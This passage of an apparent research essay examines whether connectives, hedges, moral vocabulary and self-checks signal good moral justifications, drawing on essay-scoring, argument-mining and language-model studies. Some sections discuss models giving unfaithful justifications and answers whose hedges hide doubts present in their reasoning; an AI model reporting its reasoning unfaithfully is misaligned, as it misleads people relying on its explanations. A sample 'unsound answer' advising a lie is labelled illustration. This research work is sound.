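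Readers may also call a justification good because they agree with its verdict. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They were less likely to agree with justifications they believed a model had written, regardless of who had written them. Disagreement may partly explain that belief, since people may attribute judgments they dislike to a machine. But the length of a justification and its typing errors also influenced agreement, even though typing errors don't affect whether a reason is sound.

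The last is faithfulness, which means that a justification reports the process that actually led to the answer. Suppose a model recommends keeping the illness private only because that option came first in the question, and then writes a careful paragraph about promises. The paragraph may be sound even though it is unfaithful. A report that the model chose the first option would be faithful, but would give the manager no reason to follow the advice. Galatolo and colleagues similarly write that the validity of the reasoning behind a piece of advice is independent of its origin.

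The process behind an answer still matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model's next one. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author of the paper who teaches philosophy at the university, accepts that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, including a newspaper's ethics columnist, but says that calling this expertise assumes the AI does more than give plausible-sounding advice.

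One sound answer is therefore evidence of performance. To test competence, the paper proposes asking questions absent from the models' training data and systematically changing each question's details, some morally relevant and others not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. For the manager, an infectious illness should change the answer, but a different day of the week should not. The wording should not matter either, yet the paper cites models that gave opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a brief reply instead of choosing from a list.

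May does not think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. Zhu and Lazar agree that the difference between performance and competence raises deep questions, but argue that researchers have overstated the evidence that models reason badly. Neither position affects how to grade a single justification, because the grade depends only on the reasons in the text.

### Soundness without a settled moral theory

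One objection is that nobody can say which reasons are good without first knowing which moral theory is true. Galatolo and colleagues say that the lack of consensus in ethical theory is a serious problem for any system meant to identify the right action, and that cultures reach different verdicts on the same act. The manager's case is a mild example. A strict utilitarian would care about the promise only because of the effects of breaking it, such as the employee's distress and a loss of trust. Someone with a different theory would say that the promise matters in itself. If they can't agree on why a promise is a reason, it is hard to see how a grader could score an answer that relies on one.

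The best reply is that many defects are defects whichever theory is true. A circular argument gives no support to its conclusion in any theory. Neither the utilitarian nor the critic can use the fact that the colleague joined last year without a further premise that makes it matter. Both should want an answer to take account of the work he is covering, since it affects the consequences and what the manager owes him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even a theory on which only pleasure matters involves weighing, because one person's pleasure can compete with another's. The entry mentions Kant's categorical imperative and some rule-based forms of consequentialism as possible exceptions, where considerations don't compete, but people who apply those theories still need the facts.

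*Limitations of Computational Morality* points to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. Its advantage is that people can reason about ethics without first adopting a moral theory. But two careful people may end up with different principles, and the method cannot determine which of them is right.

So the reply works for detecting bad justifications but is much weaker for ranking good ones. A grader can reject a circular answer with some confidence. But if one answer defends a harmless lie on utilitarian grounds, another condemns it on Kantian grounds, and each deals fairly with the other's best point, the grader may have no neutral way to choose. Graders can also disagree for reasons other than moral theory. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* warns that annotators with different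 backgrounds, experiences and values may disagree even about whether an argument is logically well formed.

### Four answers to the manager

A sound answer to the manager's question, with plenty of connectives, might read:

> I would keep her illness private, because she relied on your promise when she told you about it. Your colleague has a reason to ask, since he is covering her work, but he only needs to know when she will be back. You can tell him that without breaking your promise, and you don't have to lie, because you can decline to say why she is away.

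The same answer without the connectives is choppier:

> Her illness should stay private. She relied on your promise when she confided in you. Your colleague does have a reason to ask. He is covering her work. He needs only the date of her return to do that. You can help him without lying or breaking your promise by giving him only that date and declining to say why she is away.

An unsound answer can use the same six connectives in the same order:

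> Keep the illness private, because it would be inappropriate to disclose it. It would be inappropriate, since this is not something you should share. Your colleague is naturally curious. However, he joined the team only last year, so he has no claim to any information. A refusal might seem cold, because people like an answer. Therefore, tell him that she is on holiday.

It can also do without them:

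> Keep the illness private. It would be inappropriate to disclose it. This is not something you should share. Your colleague is naturally curious. He joined the team only last year. He has no claim to any information. A refusal might seem cold. People like an answer. Tell him that she is on holiday.

All four answers advise the manager not to reveal the illness, so a reader who cared only about that would approve of them all. On a scale from 1 to 3, reasonable grades would be:

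| | Sound, with connectives | Sound, without | Unsound, with connectives | Unsound, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connectives | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Acceptable premises | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Relevant premises | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient premises | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Strongest opposing consideration | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict fits the reasons | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The sound answers are based on the promise and the employee's reliance on it. They acknowledge the colleague's best reason for asking, explain how much information it entitles him to, and propose an option that respects both people. A stricter grader might want them to mention that an infectious illness would change the advice, but nothing in the manager's question suggests one.

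The unsound answers begin with circular reasoning, since "inappropriate to disclose" and "not something you should share" mean much the same. They never mention the promise. They reduce the colleague's reason for asking to curiosity, dismiss it because he is new, and leave out the work he is covering. They recommend lying because a refusal might seem cold, but they don't compare lying with giving him the date. A utilitarian might accept a harmless lie here and a Kantian would not, but both should reject this argument for it.

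A program that counted connectives would give the sound and unsound versions with connectives the same score. If it counted them per 100 words, the unsound version would score higher, 9.5 against 8.2, because it is shorter. These four invented answers show that the count can completely fail to track the grade, but not how often this happens in real answers.

Removing the connectives changes what the answers assert. In the choppy version of the sound answer, the reader has to work out that the date of her return is a reply to the colleague's need, so that version might lose a point for clarity. In the unsound answer, "so" adds the false claim that he has no right to any information because he is new. Without "so", the answer only places the two statements side by side. Most readers would probably infer the same link, which is why the grades are equal, but strictly speaking the version with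 connectives contains more mistakes.

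## Markers and quality in essays and argument corpora

The case for connectives as a sign of good justification assumes that writers who mark more of the relations between their statements have worked out more of those relations. Student essays can be used to test this, because trained raters have scored thousands of them and a program can count the connectives. Most of the essays are not about ethics, and the scores reward vocabulary and organisation as well as good reasons. But if writers who use more connectives generally think more clearly, the better essays should contain more connectives.

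### How researchers count connectives

The simplest way to measure how often a text uses connectives is with a word list. A program counts the listed words in the text and divides by the total number of words. If the list contains "for", "and" and "because", the program counts four matches in the 16-word sentence "I waited for an hour and a half because I had promised, and he never came", or 25 per 100 words. But "for" only introduces a length of time, and the first "and" is part of "an hour and a half". Only "because" and the second "and" join statements, so the true rate is 12.5 per 100.

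Many studies take their word lists from standard programs. Lu and Hu (2024), in *Sense-aware connective-based indices of cohesion and their relationship to cohesion ratings*, examine one such program, the Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Cohesion. Cohesion refers to the explicit links in a text, such as connectives and repeated words. The tool's list of causal connectives has 41 items, including "condition", "make" and "only". It checks the grammar of the sentence for only two of them, "since" and "so", so it would count "make" in "we make dinner" as a causal connective.

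A better method is to label each occurrence with its meaning, which is called sense disambiguation. Lu and Hu used a program that Pitler and Nenkova built in 2009 from the Penn corpus. It uses sentence structure to identify words that work as connectives and to classify them by the corpus's four types of relation. To test the program, two people labelled 1,005 possible connectives in 30 student essays. They set aside 106 that were unclear or wrong for the context, most of them in the ten low-scoring essays. The program's labels matched theirs on 90.4% of the rest.

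Researchers also have to choose whether to count every use of a connective or the number of different connectives. A student who writes "because" ten times scores ten on the first measure and one on the second, while a student who writes "because", "although" and "therefore" once each scores three on both.

### Why length misleads

Suppose that in some set of essays the number of connectives correlates with quality at 0.40, which looks promising. As one would expect, the number of connectives also correlates with length, at 0.80, and length correlates with quality at 0.50. The partial correlation estimates how connectives and quality are related among essays of the same length. Writing $M$ for the number of markers, $Q$ for quality and $L$ for length, it is

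$$r_{MQ\cdot L} = \frac{r_{MQ} - r_{ML}\,r_{QL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ML}^2)(1-r_{QL}^2)}} = \frac{0.40 - 0.80 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75}} = 0.$$

Length accounts for the whole correlation, so among essays of equal length, the number of connectives does not predict quality. The partial correlation would be 0.19 if the original correlation had been 0.50, and −0.19 if it had been 0.30. In the second case, essays with more connectives would tend to be worse than others of the same length.

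Dividing by the number of words is a simpler correction for length. It works fairly well for the total number of connectives but badly for the number of different connectives, because writers soon run out of new ones. A 1,000-word essay is unlikely to contain ten times as many different connectives as a 100-word essay, so its rate will probably be lower however good it is.

Either correction can also remove something real, since some essays are long because the student thought of more reasons.

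### What the essay studies found

McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010), in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, collected 120 argumentative essays by first-year students at Mississippi State University. Half were about equality or feminism, so they are closer to ethics than most student writing. Writing tutors scored the essays from 1 to 6 on a scale designed for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The researchers used Coh-Metrix, a text analysis program, to measure cohesion in 26 ways. Thirteen measures counted connectives, and the other 13 measured how much sentences repeated the same words and ideas.

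None of the 26 measures differed significantly between the higher- and lower-rated essays, and none correlated significantly with the marks. Length is a minor concern here, since all the essays had between 500 and 1,000 words and the higher-rated ones were only slightly longer (an average of 749 words, against 700). Sophisticated language did predict the marks. Essays with more words before the main verb scored higher (r = 0.34), as did those with a more varied vocabulary (r = 0.20), while essays that relied more on common words scored lower (r = −0.35). Together these three features explained 22% of the variation in marks.

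The researchers looked for differences in only 80 of the essays, a sample small enough to easily miss a correlation of 0.2. Connectives may therefore have been weakly related to quality, but a correlation that weak would be little help to a grader.

Two of the essays discuss whether Marx would now call television, instead of religion, the opium of the masses. They are about the same length and use connectives and repeated words to about the same extent, but one got a high mark and the other a low one. According to McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy, the better essay has a clearer thesis, stays on topic and connects its main ideas, none of which the count measures. They also cite a four-sentence example that Witte and Faigley published in 1981. The first sentence says that a quarterback throws the ball to another player, the second that many sports use balls, the third that most balls are spheres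 but a football is not, and the fourth that the player leaps to catch the ball. Every sentence mentions a ball, and the "but" is correct, yet the two middle sentences are irrelevant to the play being described.

Perhaps the tutors cared little about how well the essays held together. For *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, Crossley and McNamara (2010) had two experienced composition teachers judge this directly. The teachers read 184 essays from the same university, 100 of which were also in the other study, and gave each essay an overall mark and scores on 14 features. Coherence, meaning how well the reader could make sense of the whole, correlated with the overall mark at 0.80, more than any other feature. Cohesion, which the teachers judged by how strongly the ideas were connected, came third at 0.65.

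The correlation of 0.80 is probably too high. The teachers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.37 for coherence and 0.53 for the overall mark. When scores are this noisy, two-rater averages for two separate qualities should correlate at no more than about 0.61, even if the qualities themselves are perfectly correlated. A third rater settled the largest disagreements, which would raise this limit a little. Each teacher's general impression of an essay probably affected both scores.

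Still, the teachers valued coherence, and connectives did not give them a sense of it. They judged essays with more connectives of time (correlation −0.24) or more conjunctions of cause, the class that includes "because" (−0.21), to be less coherent. The one exception was subordinating conjunctions taken together, such as "until", "though" and "since", which correlated positively with coherence (0.24). Crossley and McNamara suspect that this measure actually reflected complex sentences. These are the strongest results from a large set of measures, so some may be due to chance.

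They attribute the negative correlations to how much the teachers already knew about the topics. Readers who know little about a subject need the writer to spell out how the ideas are related, but those who know more can work it out for themselves. Earlier research found that doing so sometimes helps them understand a text better. The correlations are also consistent with weaker writers using "then" and "because" to string sentences together when they have no better plan.

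Lu and Hu had far more essays, and their results suggest that some negative correlations come from counting words without regard to how they are used. They studied 3,911 argumentative essays by American school pupils who were learning English. Trained raters scored each essay for cohesion from 1 to 5. Lu and Hu first tried 25 measures based on word lists. Only three correlated with these scores at a strength of 0.1 or more, and all three correlations were negative, the strongest being −0.12. They then tried 34 measures that took account of each word's meaning. Of these, 23 reached 0.1, 19 of them positive. The four negative ones all measured words such as "and" and "for" in places where they did not connect statements. The word-list measures had combined connecting and non-connecting uses, which correlate with cohesion scores in opposite directions.

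The number of different connectives had the highest correlation with the cohesion score, 0.38. Lu and Hu acknowledge that length may have inflated this correlation, but length can't explain all of it. Length correlated with the cohesion score at only 0.22, so the correlation after controlling for length must be at least 0.32, however closely length and the number of different connectives are related.

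A more serious problem is that, to get the top score, an essay had to link its ideas with a variety of devices, including "transitional words and phrases". Raters who follow this scoring guide will prefer essays with a wider range of connectives, whether or not the connectives improve the argument. Even so, the best statistical model using all 59 measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

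The relation to the scores also depended on the type of connective. It was weakest for contingency connectives, such as "because", "so" and "if". The number of different contingency connectives had some correlation with the scores, but their rate per word had almost none. Connectives of comparison, such as "although", and of expansion correlated more strongly. The raters scored only cohesion, so this difference doesn't show that these connectives track how well a justification answers objections.

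In all these studies, different students wrote the essays with many connectives and the essays with few. Crossley and McNamara (2016), in *Say more and be more coherent*, avoided this by changing the essays. They had 35 students write two essays each and then spend 15 minutes adding to each one. An expert in how people understand texts revised both the original and the longer version to make them more cohesive. Expert raters then scored all four versions of each essay, 280 texts in total, for overall quality and coherence.

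The expert's revisions raised the scores for both quality and coherence. The students' additions raised only the quality score, and essays with both changes scored higher for quality than essays with only the revisions. So the content affected the quality score, in addition to how well the writer had connected it.

### How the results fit together

| Study | Essays | What raters scored | Result |
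|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy | 120, by university students | Overall quality | No significant relation with connectives |
| Crossley and McNamara, 2010 | 184, from the same university | Coherence | Mostly weak negative correlations |
| Lu and Hu, word lists | 3,911, by learners of English | Cohesion | Weak negative correlations |
| Lu and Hu, labelled meanings | The same 3,911 | Cohesion | Mostly positive, up to 0.38 |
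| Crossley and McNamara, 2016 | 70, each in four versions | Quality and coherence | Expert revision raised both |

These seemingly contradictory results can all be true, partly because comparing writers is different from revising their essays. Suppose Ann uses five connectives per 100 words and gets a mark of 3, while Ben uses three and gets a mark of 5. Between the two, more connectives go with a lower mark. If an expert then adds one well-chosen connective per 100 words to each essay, both marks might rise by half a point. The correlation between writers would still be negative, even though the added connectives improved both essays.

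The expert also had to judge how the student's ideas were related. Changing "He was tired. He snapped at her" to "He snapped at her because he was tired" requires deciding that the tiredness explains the snapping. If the student already meant this, the revision makes the thought easier to follow; otherwise, the expert has added a thought. Either could explain the higher marks, which do not show what would happen if someone inserted connectives without considering whether they were right.

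Readers' familiarity with the subject also matters. The raters in 2010 could probably fill in missing links about equality or television without much effort. Most people can do the same with promises or lying to friends, so connectives may make little difference to how they judge an everyday moral argument. Connectives could matter more in an unfamiliar case, such as a dispute about organ allocation, where readers need the writer to explain why a fact is relevant.

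Finally, the highest positive correlations in the table come from raters who scored cohesion, or how well the pupils had linked their ideas. The relation tends to be weaker when raters score overall quality. Lu and Hu cite a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues that found no significant correlation between quality and logical connectives in either application letters or argumentative essays by Chinese university students writing in English.

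Essays therefore give little support to the claim that writers who mark more relations have worked out more of them. At most, they show that a wide range of correctly used connectives goes with better organised writing among people who are still learning the language. Leading language models are past that stage, so their answers may vary much less in this way. The students also had no particular reason to add connectives, unlike people who game an automated essay scorer.

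### Finding arguments and grading them

Connectives are more useful for argument mining. Rocha, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Genre Argument Mining*, describe connectives and similar phrases as strong clues to where the claims and premises in a text are and which is which. So they trained models to add the phrases writers had left out, hoping that another program would then find the arguments more easily. This helped with some collections of texts but not others.

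Their example is a paragraph from a student essay on advertising. The student wrote "However" before the point that advertising is not sufficient in itself, and "In my opinion" before the main claim, that advertising is the major reason for high sales. The version with added phrases begins its four statements with "Indeed", "However", "Furthermore" and "In fact". The structure may be easier to see, but the main claim is now presented as a fact instead of an opinion, without any new evidence.

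Rocha and colleagues also tested whether models could choose the right linking phrase. The premise that humanity must embrace clean energy supports the claim "we should introduce carbon taxes" but counts against "we should abolish carbon taxes". A writer would introduce the premise with something like "because" in the first case and "although" in the second. On 600 test items, BERT chose a phrase of the right general type 44% of the time. Training on similar examples raised this to 89%, but training on only some of the sentence patterns could leave it as low as 54%. Here too, the right choice depends on which side the premise supports, not on how good the premise is.

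Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested whether programs that detect arguments rely on connectives. They used 17 datasets of sentences from sources including medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets. People had labelled each sentence as containing an argument or not, though the datasets defined arguments differently. The researchers trained four models on each dataset and tested them on all 17. They then repeated the experiment after removing function words, connectives and punctuation, which took out about half the words. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily".

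In another experiment, they trained each model on 16 datasets together and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the average F1 scores. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Trained on one dataset, full text | Words removed | Trained on 16, full text | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
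| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

When the models were trained on one dataset, removing the words made almost no difference to three of the four. Only WRAP got significantly worse, and it was the only model with extra training designed to help it recognise arguments on new topics. The other three had apparently learned which subjects tended to appear in sentences labelled as arguments. That works well on other sentences from the same dataset, where the best models averaged 0.79, but fails when the subjects change.

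Connectives may still be useful for finding arguments. They and other function words are much the same in every dataset, so they should be a good basis for recognising arguments on new topics. The three models were already close to guessing on most unfamiliar datasets, so removing words could not lower their scores much. When Feger and colleagues trained them on 16 datasets together, which gave a wider mix of subjects, BERT and RoBERTa did significantly worse with the words removed. But the declines were still small, and connectives were only some of the words the researchers removed.

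In one dataset of sentences from an online debate site, the labels depend on five expressions: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". The best model scored 0.96 on it, higher than on any other dataset. Without function words and connectives, no model scored above 0.59. Models trained on this dataset scored at most 0.63 on the others, and sometimes below 0.5, because they had learned the five expressions, which were enough for the high score. A program trained to grade arguments could likewise learn to look for a few words if the good arguments in its training data happened to share them.

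Even a program that detected arguments perfectly would not measure their quality. It would correctly label "The lie was wrong because it was a Tuesday" as an argument, although the reason is irrelevant.

### Moral language and the quality of arguments

Testing whether connectives track argument quality requires arguments with quality scores, such as the debate posts that Wachsmuth and colleagues scored for cogency and other qualities. A direct test would be to count the connectives in each post, control for length and compare the result with the cogency scores.

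Kobbe, Rehbein and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Morality in Argumentation*, looked for appeals to moral values in the same 320 posts, using a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Two of them read every post. Both found moral content in 165 posts and neither did in 68, but they disagreed about the other 87.

Kobbe (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Structured Explanations for Arguments from Consequences*, compares these labels with the quality scores. Posts with moral content had slightly higher overall quality (a correlation of 0.19). The correlation was stronger for emotional appeal (0.31) than for cogency (0.10), and the latter could easily be due to chance with this number of posts. Moral content seems to have made posts more moving but not much more logical. Post length may also explain some of these correlations.

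By contrast, appeals to care, which include warnings about harm, correlated with cogency (0.24) almost as much as with overall quality (0.25). This is probably because harm is often relevant to what people should do, so a post that mentions it is more likely to contain a good premise. If so, the higher score comes from the reason given and not from moral language as such.

People assigned all these labels by reading the posts, which is much more reliable than counting moral words. Some entries in the widely used Moral Foundations Dictionary match any word with the same beginning. As Kobbe and colleagues point out, "church*" matches "Churchill", which then counts as a reference to purity, and "defen*" matches "defenestration", which counts as a reference to care. "Fair" counts as fairness even when it means a funfair, and "I could never hurt you" counts as a mention of harm. Kobbe and colleagues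 also trained a simple classifier on tweets using counts from this dictionary. When they applied it to the debate posts, its F1 score for care was 0.06, compared with 0.26 for labels assigned at random.

For a larger test, Kobbe used a BERT model to predict moral content in more than 30,000 arguments from IBM on 71 topics, including assisted suicide and targeted killing. Crowd workers had judged each argument good or bad. Predicted moral content correlated with quality at 0.08, explaining less than 1% of the variation. The model made many mistakes, with an F1 score of only 0.44 for moral content in the debate posts. Such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the true figure is probably higher. But even with labels from human readers, the correlation on the smaller collection was only 0.19.

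Kobbe also looked for signs that moral language persuades people. Using transcripts of more than 3,600 political speeches, he had the model predict the moral content of passages just before the audience applauded or laughed. Moral content was positively associated with applause (0.10) and negatively associated with laughter (−0.11). However, applause is a rough measure of persuasion, since many people at a political speech already agree with the speaker.

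## Markers in models' moral answers

Student essays and debate posts show how markers relate to quality in human writing. Language models learned from such text, but later training changed how they word their answers. A marker that is only weakly related to quality in student essays could be more strongly related to it in models' answers, or unrelated to it.

### How models' arguments differ from people's

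On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) took 13,498 posts on social and political subjects, along with the most and least popular reply to each, all from before language models were in wide use. They compared the human replies with replies to the same posts by three models that are now old: GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Software measured 301 features of each reply's wording and gave it 27 scores for argument quality, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

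The models repeated words more than people did, and the number of different words divided by the total was on average 0.20 lower in their replies. Length may explain some of this, since any writer repeats more words as a text goes on, but the gap was still 0.11 on a measure that partly allows for length. People more often referred to others in the discussion and asked the poster to justify a claim.

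The software nevertheless gave the models' replies higher scores, by 0.18 for cogency, 0.24 for effectiveness and 0.31 for impact. One pair of replies suggests that these scores may have little to do with the reasons given. Both answered a post about automation making people pointless. A forum user wrote that Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week and that people now work longer hours than ever. GPT-3.5 wrote that automation could create jobs nobody has imagined yet, and mentioned social media managers as a job that didn't exist 20 years ago. Each reply makes a relevant point with some historical support, but the software scored the forum user's reply at 0.23 for impact and GPT-3.5's at 0.99.

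The software was trained to predict human ratings, and Dönmez and colleagues call its scores noisy proxies. They found that the quality scores alone could distinguish models' replies from people's with 98% accuracy. People's arguments vary widely in quality, so the two groups' scores would probably overlap much more if they measured only the quality of the reasons. The scores probably partly reflect a style that the three models share.

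### Connectives as a sign of deeper reasoning

Some researchers already treat connectives in models' answers as evidence of reasoning. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has to accept. Human players give away about 28% on average. Most of the models usually split the money equally, and otherwise tended to give away more than half.

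The researchers compared the explanations by counting connectives such as "because" and "therefore", taken from lists in the Penn Discourse Treebank, and clauses beginning with "if". They describe these counts as approximating how much justification an answer contains. One model, DeepSeek V3, used more connectives, and a wider range of them, when it proposed an equal split than when it favoured one side. The researchers conclude that this indicates "deeper reasoning".

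Inferring the depth of justification from its amount is a big step. "I'll split it equally, because that is fair, and it is fair because we get the same" uses "because" twice, but its second reason adds little to the first. "I'll give you eight dollars, because you may need it more" uses it once and gives a reason that is at least as good. The comparison is also weak evidence about DeepSeek. Einwiller and colleagues give no figures for the difference, and DeepSeek deviated so little from equal splits that there can't have been many unequal ones to compare.

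### Hedges in essays and everyday dilemmas

Newer models still hedge differently from people, at least in essays. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays each from experts, non-experts and recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ethics was one of the topics. Bakhshi separated hedges that limit a claim or tie it to evidence, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without a clear basis. "This raises deep and complex questions" would be an example of performed hesitancy.

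| Hedges per sentence | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting a claim or citing evidence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Both together | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.356 |

Performed hesitancy appeared about twice as often in the models' answers as in those of either group of people. But a program that counted all hedges together would show almost no difference between the models and the experts.

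These figures have two limitations. A language model labelled the hedges, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against human readers' labels. The models, unlike the human writers, also had instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have encouraged it.

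Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted hedges on a much larger scale, in answers about everyday morality. They took 2,939 conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) decided who was at fault and explained the verdict in one paragraph. The researchers scored each explanation by the number of boosters minus the number of hedges per 100 words.

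The researchers left "should" out of the word lists because it usually expresses an obligation, and "however" because it organises the text. They also left out "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after reading 200 uses of these words and finding no hedges among them. In "your reaction seems reasonable", for example, "seems" is the hedge and "reasonable" is the moral judgment. They kept "could" as a hedge, so "you could apologise" lowers the score even though it is a suggestion, not an expression of doubt.

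They then rewrote every post in two ways. One version kept the first person but removed the Reddit language, and the other was a neutral story about "the main person". The neutral story produced the shift of 0.082 towards confidence mentioned earlier, and the first-person version produced a shift of 0.048. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so the larger shift amounts to only one more booster, or one fewer hedge, in every 13 explanations.

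Even that overstates the effect of point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first version produced more than half of the larger shift without changing the narrator. Also, only the instructions for the two rewritten versions included a request for "a clear judgment". The difference between those versions, 0.034, is a better estimate of the effect of changing "I" to "the main person".

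The verdicts changed much more than the wording. After these rewrites, 24.3% of verdicts differed from the originals, compared with about 8% when a model judged the same post again. Someone who read only the explanation would have had very little warning that the verdict depended on how the story was told.

### Reconsideration and unstable verdicts

When models write out their reasoning before answering, the text often includes self-questioning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied this in three models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning switched on, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Each judged 1,200 posts, most of them rewritten in some way, under three sets of instructions. One set put the verdict before the explanation, another put the explanation first, and the third moved the instructions to a separate message at the start of the conversation. Neither the rewriting nor the change in instructions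 alters the moral facts, so the verdict should stay the same.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked where the original model checked itself in its reasoning. A check could be a question such as "Wait, am I being too harsh?" or an attempt to make the best case for the person the model went on to blame. The three verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time when the reasoning contained checks under all three sets of instructions, and 76.2% of the time when it contained none.

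Hard cases could explain both the models' second thoughts and their unstable verdicts, so second thoughts may only appear to have made the models less reliable. If a flatmate keeps eating food with someone else's name on it, there is little to reconsider, and the verdict will probably be the same whatever the instructions. If a woman misses her brother's wedding to look after a friend in crisis, a careful judge will hesitate, and slightly different instructions may change the verdict.

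Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour this explanation. They report that when one model checked its reasoning about a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time, as one would expect if the dilemma prompted the checks. The strength of this evidence depends on how common checking was overall, and the paper gives two different figures. If 45.8% of the reasoning contained checks, as the main text reports, then 85.2% is a strong sign that models checked their reasoning on the same dilemmas. If 85.6% did, as the appendix reports, the models would have matched about that often by chance.

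Comparing models with and without written reasoning is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions 69.2% of the time with written reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1 did so 61.3% of the time and DeepSeek V3, which answers without reasoning first, 58.6%. If checking made verdicts much less stable, the models that reasoned should have been less consistent, but they were slightly more consistent. Reasoning may have made verdicts more consistent in other ways, hiding some harm from checking, but hard cases are the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

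Counting checks is also a poor way to measure their quality. Gemini rated a check as strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict, and it recorded whether the model had sided with one person before fairly considering both.

| Share of reasoning with | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check | 85.1% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| A strong check | 50.0% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
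| An early verdict | 51.2% | 55.1% | 68.4% |

The three models checked themselves almost equally often, but Claude's checks were strong far more often than QwQ's. Almost all of QwQ's checks were simple reconsiderations, often beginning with "but wait", and only 3.7% made the best case for the other side, compared with 19.2% of Claude's. QwQ was the most likely to have picked a side early, but it also hedged the most often, so counting "wait" and "perhaps" could easily make it seem the most careful of the three.

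The ratings of strength are uncertain, since Gemini's ratings matched a human reader's on 79% of the checks compared. Stronger ratings also don't consistently go with more stable verdicts. QwQ had fewer strong checks than DeepSeek R1, but its verdicts agreed across the three sets of instructions slightly more often, at 64.0%. Stable verdicts may not be good ones either, since a model that always found the narrator at fault would be perfectly consistent.

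### Whether hedges reflect a model's confidence

A hedge could still be useful if it reflected how sure the model was. But doubts in the reasoning may not appear in the answer. In QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, expressions of uncertainty were about a third less frequent in the final explanation than in the reasoning that led to it, while in Claude they were only 3% less frequent.

Another problem is whether models use particular hedges for particular levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, with no more than one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence $s$, they had it answer the same question several more times and looked for contradictions:

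$$\text{confidence}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{new answers that contradict } s}{\text{all new answers}}$$

If two out of ten new answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.8. Liu and Cohan averaged this confidence over all sentences in which a model used a given hedge, such as "perhaps".

The method allows each model to have its own vocabulary. A model might use "perhaps" when its confidence is 0.9, which would mislead most people at first. But if it always did so, and used "possibly" only at 0.5, readers could learn what the words meant.

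Most models were less consistent. Within a set of questions, average confidence differed little between hedges, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of the mean. The averages also shifted between sets. Using a hedge's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences gave a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different one.

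For most models, the presence of a hedge carried some information, but the choice between "perhaps" and "possibly" carried little. The ranking of hedges seemed more stable when it included sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had treated as another marker. When those sentences were removed, the rank correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one small model stayed at about 0.78.

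The researchers scored the answers to these questions for accuracy, so applying the result to ethics is partly guesswork. The relation may be weaker there, because a hedge in a moral answer can mean more things. In "you should probably tell her", "probably" might express doubt about whether the husband's dating profile is recent, doubt about whether friends should get involved, or just politeness. Confidence here also measures only consistency, so a model that gave the same circular argument ten times would have a confidence of 1.

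Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models each judge 200 posts about everyday dilemmas 15 times. The more a model's verdicts varied, the more likely they were to change when the researchers altered the story, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49. Comparing that variation with the hedges in the explanations would directly test whether models hedge more when their moral verdicts are less consistent. For now, asking a model the same question several times is probably a better guide to its confidence than reading its hedges.

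### Lists of claims

Every item in a numbered list can look like another reason. A long list may be thorough or padded, so a grader has to decide how to treat the extra items.

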